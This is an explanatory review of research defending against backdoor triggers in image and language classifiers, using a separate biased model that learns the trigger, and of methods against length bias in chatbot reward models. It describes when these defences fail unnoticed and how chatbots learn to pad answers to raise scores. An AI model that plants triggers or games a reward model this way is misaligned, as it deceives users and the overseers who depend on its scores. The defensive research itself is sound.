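In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested which layers of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, provide enough information to recognise a trigger. They froze the model and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time, using film reviews of which 5% contained a trigger. With the lowest layers, the classifier's loss was very low on triggered reviews and much higher on clean ones. It had fitted the triggered reviews after 300 training steps when it used layer 1 or layer 4. Lower layers mostly represent words and phrases, which are enough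 to recognise a trigger but not to judge whether a review is favourable.

Image networks trained from random weights show a similar pattern. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, added a short branch that runs from the input straight to the classifier, and averaged its predictions with the main network's. The gradients at the two branches' outputs started out about equal in size. Within six passes over the data, the short branch's gradient on triggered images grew to more than 20 times the main network's for one simple trigger, and more than 1,000 times for two others. On clean images, the ratio stayed close to 1.

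Their explanation is that every triggered image pushes the weights in the same direction, while the gradients from varied clean images partly cancel. The short branch can use this consistent signal sooner because recognising a trigger takes few steps of processing. Without further measures, though, the main network eventually learns the trigger too.

### A branch that is removed after training

The defence that Zhu and colleagues built on this finding trains both branches together and deletes the short one afterwards. The short branch is the biased model, and the main network is the final model. During training, the combined prediction is a weighted average of the two models' class probabilities. The final model's weight is

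w = E(p) / (E(p) + E(b))

where p and b are the final and biased models' probabilities and E is entropy. If the biased model is confident about an image, with an entropy of 0.1, and the final model is not, with an entropy of 0.9, the final model gets 90% of the weight. This lets it learn clean images that the biased model happened to learn first.

The same rule would also teach the final model the trigger. After the first pass over the data, the method therefore adds terms to the loss that do the following:

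- lower the cosine similarity between the two models' internal features for each image
- increase the distance between their predicted probabilities
- push each model's features away from the other model's average features for that class in the previous pass
- keep the biased model's features close to its own previous average for the class.

The next table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, averaged over five attacks, when some of these terms are missing.

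| Terms in the loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only the added branch | 90.79% |
| All except the distance between predictions | 89.13% |
| All except staying close to the previous average | 49.69% |
| All except the similarity of features | 44.26% |
| All | 0.48% |

Adding a small branch achieves almost nothing by itself. The final model avoids the trigger only when training also forces it to differ from the biased model.

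With the full method, ten attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 succeeded 0.44% of the time on average, compared with 94.54% without a defence. Clean accuracy fell from 94.50% to 93.44%. When the training data contained no trigger, a smaller network's accuracy fell only from 91.19% to 90.37%. The defence increased training time by about a quarter.

Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence and designed their triggers to get around it, but could not control the training. The attack success rate was at most 1.90% in the three tests.

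The final model can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify triggered images. In one example, the biased model assigned a triggered image to the target class with near certainty, and the final model assigned it to a different wrong class, also with near certainty. The loss rewards the final model for disagreeing with the biased one, which it can do by choosing any class other than the target. An attacker could then no longer choose the model's answer but might still cause an error. It is unclear how often this happens, because neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate measures it.

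### Defences for language models

Tang and colleagues call their biased model a *honeypot*, a security term for bait that attracts attackers. It consists of one transformer layer and an output layer, and reads the output of the language model's first layer. The method closely resembles Learning from Failure. It trains the honeypot with generalised cross-entropy and gives little weight to examples that the honeypot finds easy. For each example, it computes

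W(x) = CE(honeypot) / average recent CE(final model)

and leaves the example out of the final model's training if W is below 0.1. If the average loss in the denominator is 0.6, the cut-off is a honeypot loss of 0.06, so the final model ignores examples whose label the honeypot gives a probability above about 94%. The honeypot trains alone for one pass first, so that it has learned the trigger before the final model starts.

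The cut-off must be neither too low nor too high. On the film reviews, with a word as the trigger, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the attack success rate from 6.52% to 34.57%, because some triggered reviews were back in the training data. Raising it to 0.4 lowered clean accuracy from 93.71% to 83.54%, because too few clean reviews were left to train the final model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, use a product of experts instead. Their biased model consists of the first few layers of a language model, and training minimises the cross-entropy of

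softmax(log p + β · log b)

where β sets the biased model's influence. The loss updates both models. As in any product of experts, the final model learns little from examples that the biased model already predicts confidently, which here should be the triggered ones.

Some influence of the wrong labels remains, so the method adds a step to counter label noise, which makes it a *denoised* product of experts. None of the four techniques tested for this step was always best. One of them, R-Drop, runs the final model twice on each example with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and penalises differences between the two predictions. On a set of news articles with a word trigger, R-Drop raised clean accuracy from 89.76% with the plain product of experts to 94.87%. The effect was much smaller on film reviews.

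The table shows results on SST-2, the set of film reviews that both studies used. The triggers are a word, a sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style, and the mixture combines the first three.

| Defence and final model | Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, RoBERTa-base | Word | 100% | 6.56% | 94.61% | 93.71% |
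| Honeypot, RoBERTa-base | Sentence | 100% | 7.71% | 94.38% | 92.39% |
| Honeypot, RoBERTa-base | Structure | 100% | 22.90% | 94.49% | 93.34% |
| Honeypot, RoBERTa-base | Style | 100% | 20.87% | 93.92% | 93.15% |
| Denoised product, BERT-base | Word | 97.81% | 6.14% | 90.94% | 91.16% |
| Denoised product, BERT-base | Sentence | 99.78% | 12.61% | 91.32% | 91.49% |
| Denoised product, BERT-base | Structure | 95.83% | 23.03% | 89.73% | 88.85% |
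| Denoised product, BERT-base | Mixture | 96.84% | 12.65% | 89.62% | 89.73% |
| Denoised product, Llama-2-7B | Word | 93.75% | 7.32% | 95.77% | 94.63% |
| Denoised product, Llama-2-7B | Sentence | 99.89% | 15.26% | 96.49% | 94.89% |
| Denoised product, Llama-2-7B | Structure | 95.18% | 19.54% | 95.88% | 93.67% |
| Denoised product, Llama-2-7B | Mixture | 91.93% | 16.33% | 94.41% | 93.85% |

The remaining attack success rates overstate the backdoor's effect because they include ordinary misclassifications. A BERT model that had never seen a trigger in training still assigned 25.22% of the restructured reviews to the target. A rate of 23.03% is therefore about as low as one could expect.

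In most of these tests, the defence lowered clean accuracy by two points or less. All of the tests involve classification, and the models are far from current. The largest, Llama-2-7B, dates from 2023, and the largest in the image experiments is ViT-B/16, a transformer with as many layers as BERT-base. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that extending their method to models that generate text would take substantial further work.

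### When the biased model misses the trigger

All these defences fail if the biased model doesn't learn the trigger before the final model does. Zhu and colleagues varied the size of their short branch and measured the attack success rate for two difficult triggers, one that slightly warps the whole image and one that differs from image to image.

| Short branch | Warping trigger | Changing trigger |
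|---|---|---|
| One block | 81.71% | 86.34% |
| Two blocks without attention | 81.41% | 88.08% |
| Two blocks with attention (standard) | 1.33% | 1.06% |
| Three blocks | 80.41% | 65.16% |

A branch that is too weak does not capture these triggers, so the main network learns them. The three-block branch learned the changing trigger quickly, but its confidence gave the triggered images a large weight in the main network's training, so the main network learned the trigger anyway. For simple triggers, the size of the branch made almost no difference. Branch size also mattered little when the main network was already pretrained, because triggered and clean images are easier to tell apart in a pretrained network.

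The honeypot has a similar weakness. It kept the attack success rate below 10% when it read any layer from 0 to 3, but the rate rose noticeably from layer 4 to layer 6, where the representations contain more of the text's meaning.

A later test casts doubt on the denoised product of experts. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), two of whom had also worked on the original paper, reimplemented the method with R-Drop and the same language model. On SST-2, the attack success rate was 90.6% with sentence structure as the trigger, compared with 23.03% in the original paper, and 85.1% with writing style as the trigger. They reproduced the good results for word and sentence triggers, which a biased model of a few layers probably captures more reliably than a change of structure or style.

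Their own version replaces the single biased model with four, each trained beforehand to recognise one type of trigger. A small additional network sets the weight of each model for each example. This lowered the rate on SST-2 to 40.0% for structure and 61.3% for style. Omitting the prior training lowered the rate for structure on SST-2 further, to 12.9%, but raised it on a set of questions from 4.2% to 99.8%. The full method also requires some clean data and a guess about which types of trigger an attacker might use.

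A defender may not notice any of these failures. In the test of branch sizes, clean accuracy varied by less than a point for each trigger, whether the defence worked or not. The defender can't measure the attack success rate either, because that requires knowing the trigger. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore choose their settings with a substitute test set. It consists of training examples on which the biased model is very confident and the final model is not, since these probably contain a trigger. But if the biased model has missed a trigger, the substitute set won't contain it, and the defence will look successful. Graf and colleagues warn of this problem when there are several triggers, and also compare how many suspicious examples each setting finds. This comparison can reveal that one setting misses a trigger only if another setting catches it.

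### Length in reward models

A *reward model* scores a chatbot's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers with people's preferred one marked, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If people often prefer the longer answer, the reward model can learn to score length instead of quality, and the chatbot learns to pad its answers. Nobody planted this cue, but the chatbot's training has an effect similar to an attacker's because it searches for whatever raises the score. Even a slight remaining preference for length can therefore matter more than it would in an ordinary classifier.

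Reward models commonly treat the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where r is the score. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) applies the product of experts to length bias. With only two possible outcomes, this means adding the two models' score differences. If ℓ is the score of a biased model that uses length, the combined prediction in its simplest form is

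σ([r(A) − r(B)] + [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)]).

Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs, and the biased model has learned to give the longer answer a 0.8 probability of being preferred. The table shows how strongly each kind of pair influences an untrained final model, which scores both answers equally.

| Preferred answer | Share of pairs | Pull per pair, ordinary training | Total pull | Pull per pair, product of experts | Total pull |
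|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 80% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Shorter | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

In ordinary training, the pull towards longer answers is four times as strong as the pull towards shorter ones. With the product of experts, the two are equal, so the final model does not learn to use length and must predict people's choices from other features. Chatbot training then uses only this model's score, r.

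*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality by giving a single reward model an output head for each. A training penalty discourages correlation between the two heads, and *ODIN* discards the length head before the chatbot's training begins. The length head serves as the biased model, and the penalty resembles the independence penalty in ReBias.

Scores can have no correlation with length and still favor a particular length. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 words scored 0, 1 and 0, the correlation would be zero, but a chatbot could raise its score by always writing 200 words. Longer answers are also sometimes better because they explain more, so removing every correlation with length would remove part of what people value.

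*ODIN* compares methods by the trade-off between an answer's score and its length, since padding can raise a score without improving the answer. It reports that its method achieves a clearly better trade-off than the baselines with two algorithms for training the chatbot, PPO and ReMax. This means higher scores at a given length or shorter answers at a given score, so answers are not always shorter. The baselines included simpler remedies, such as a length penalty and a cap on the reward. Their best results required tuning several settings together, and the experiments gave no clear rule for choosing those settings.

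*ODIN* focuses on verbosity and leaves other ways of exploiting a reward model to future work. A program can count words, which gives a length head an exact target to learn from. A confident tone or flattery is harder to measure, so a style head would need labels or an assumption about what the unwanted style looks like. Weighting pairs of answers, as in *Patterning in Practice*, is another option, but someone still has to decide which pairs show the unwanted preference. Both methods against length bias predate the chatbots now in use, so their results may not apply to them.
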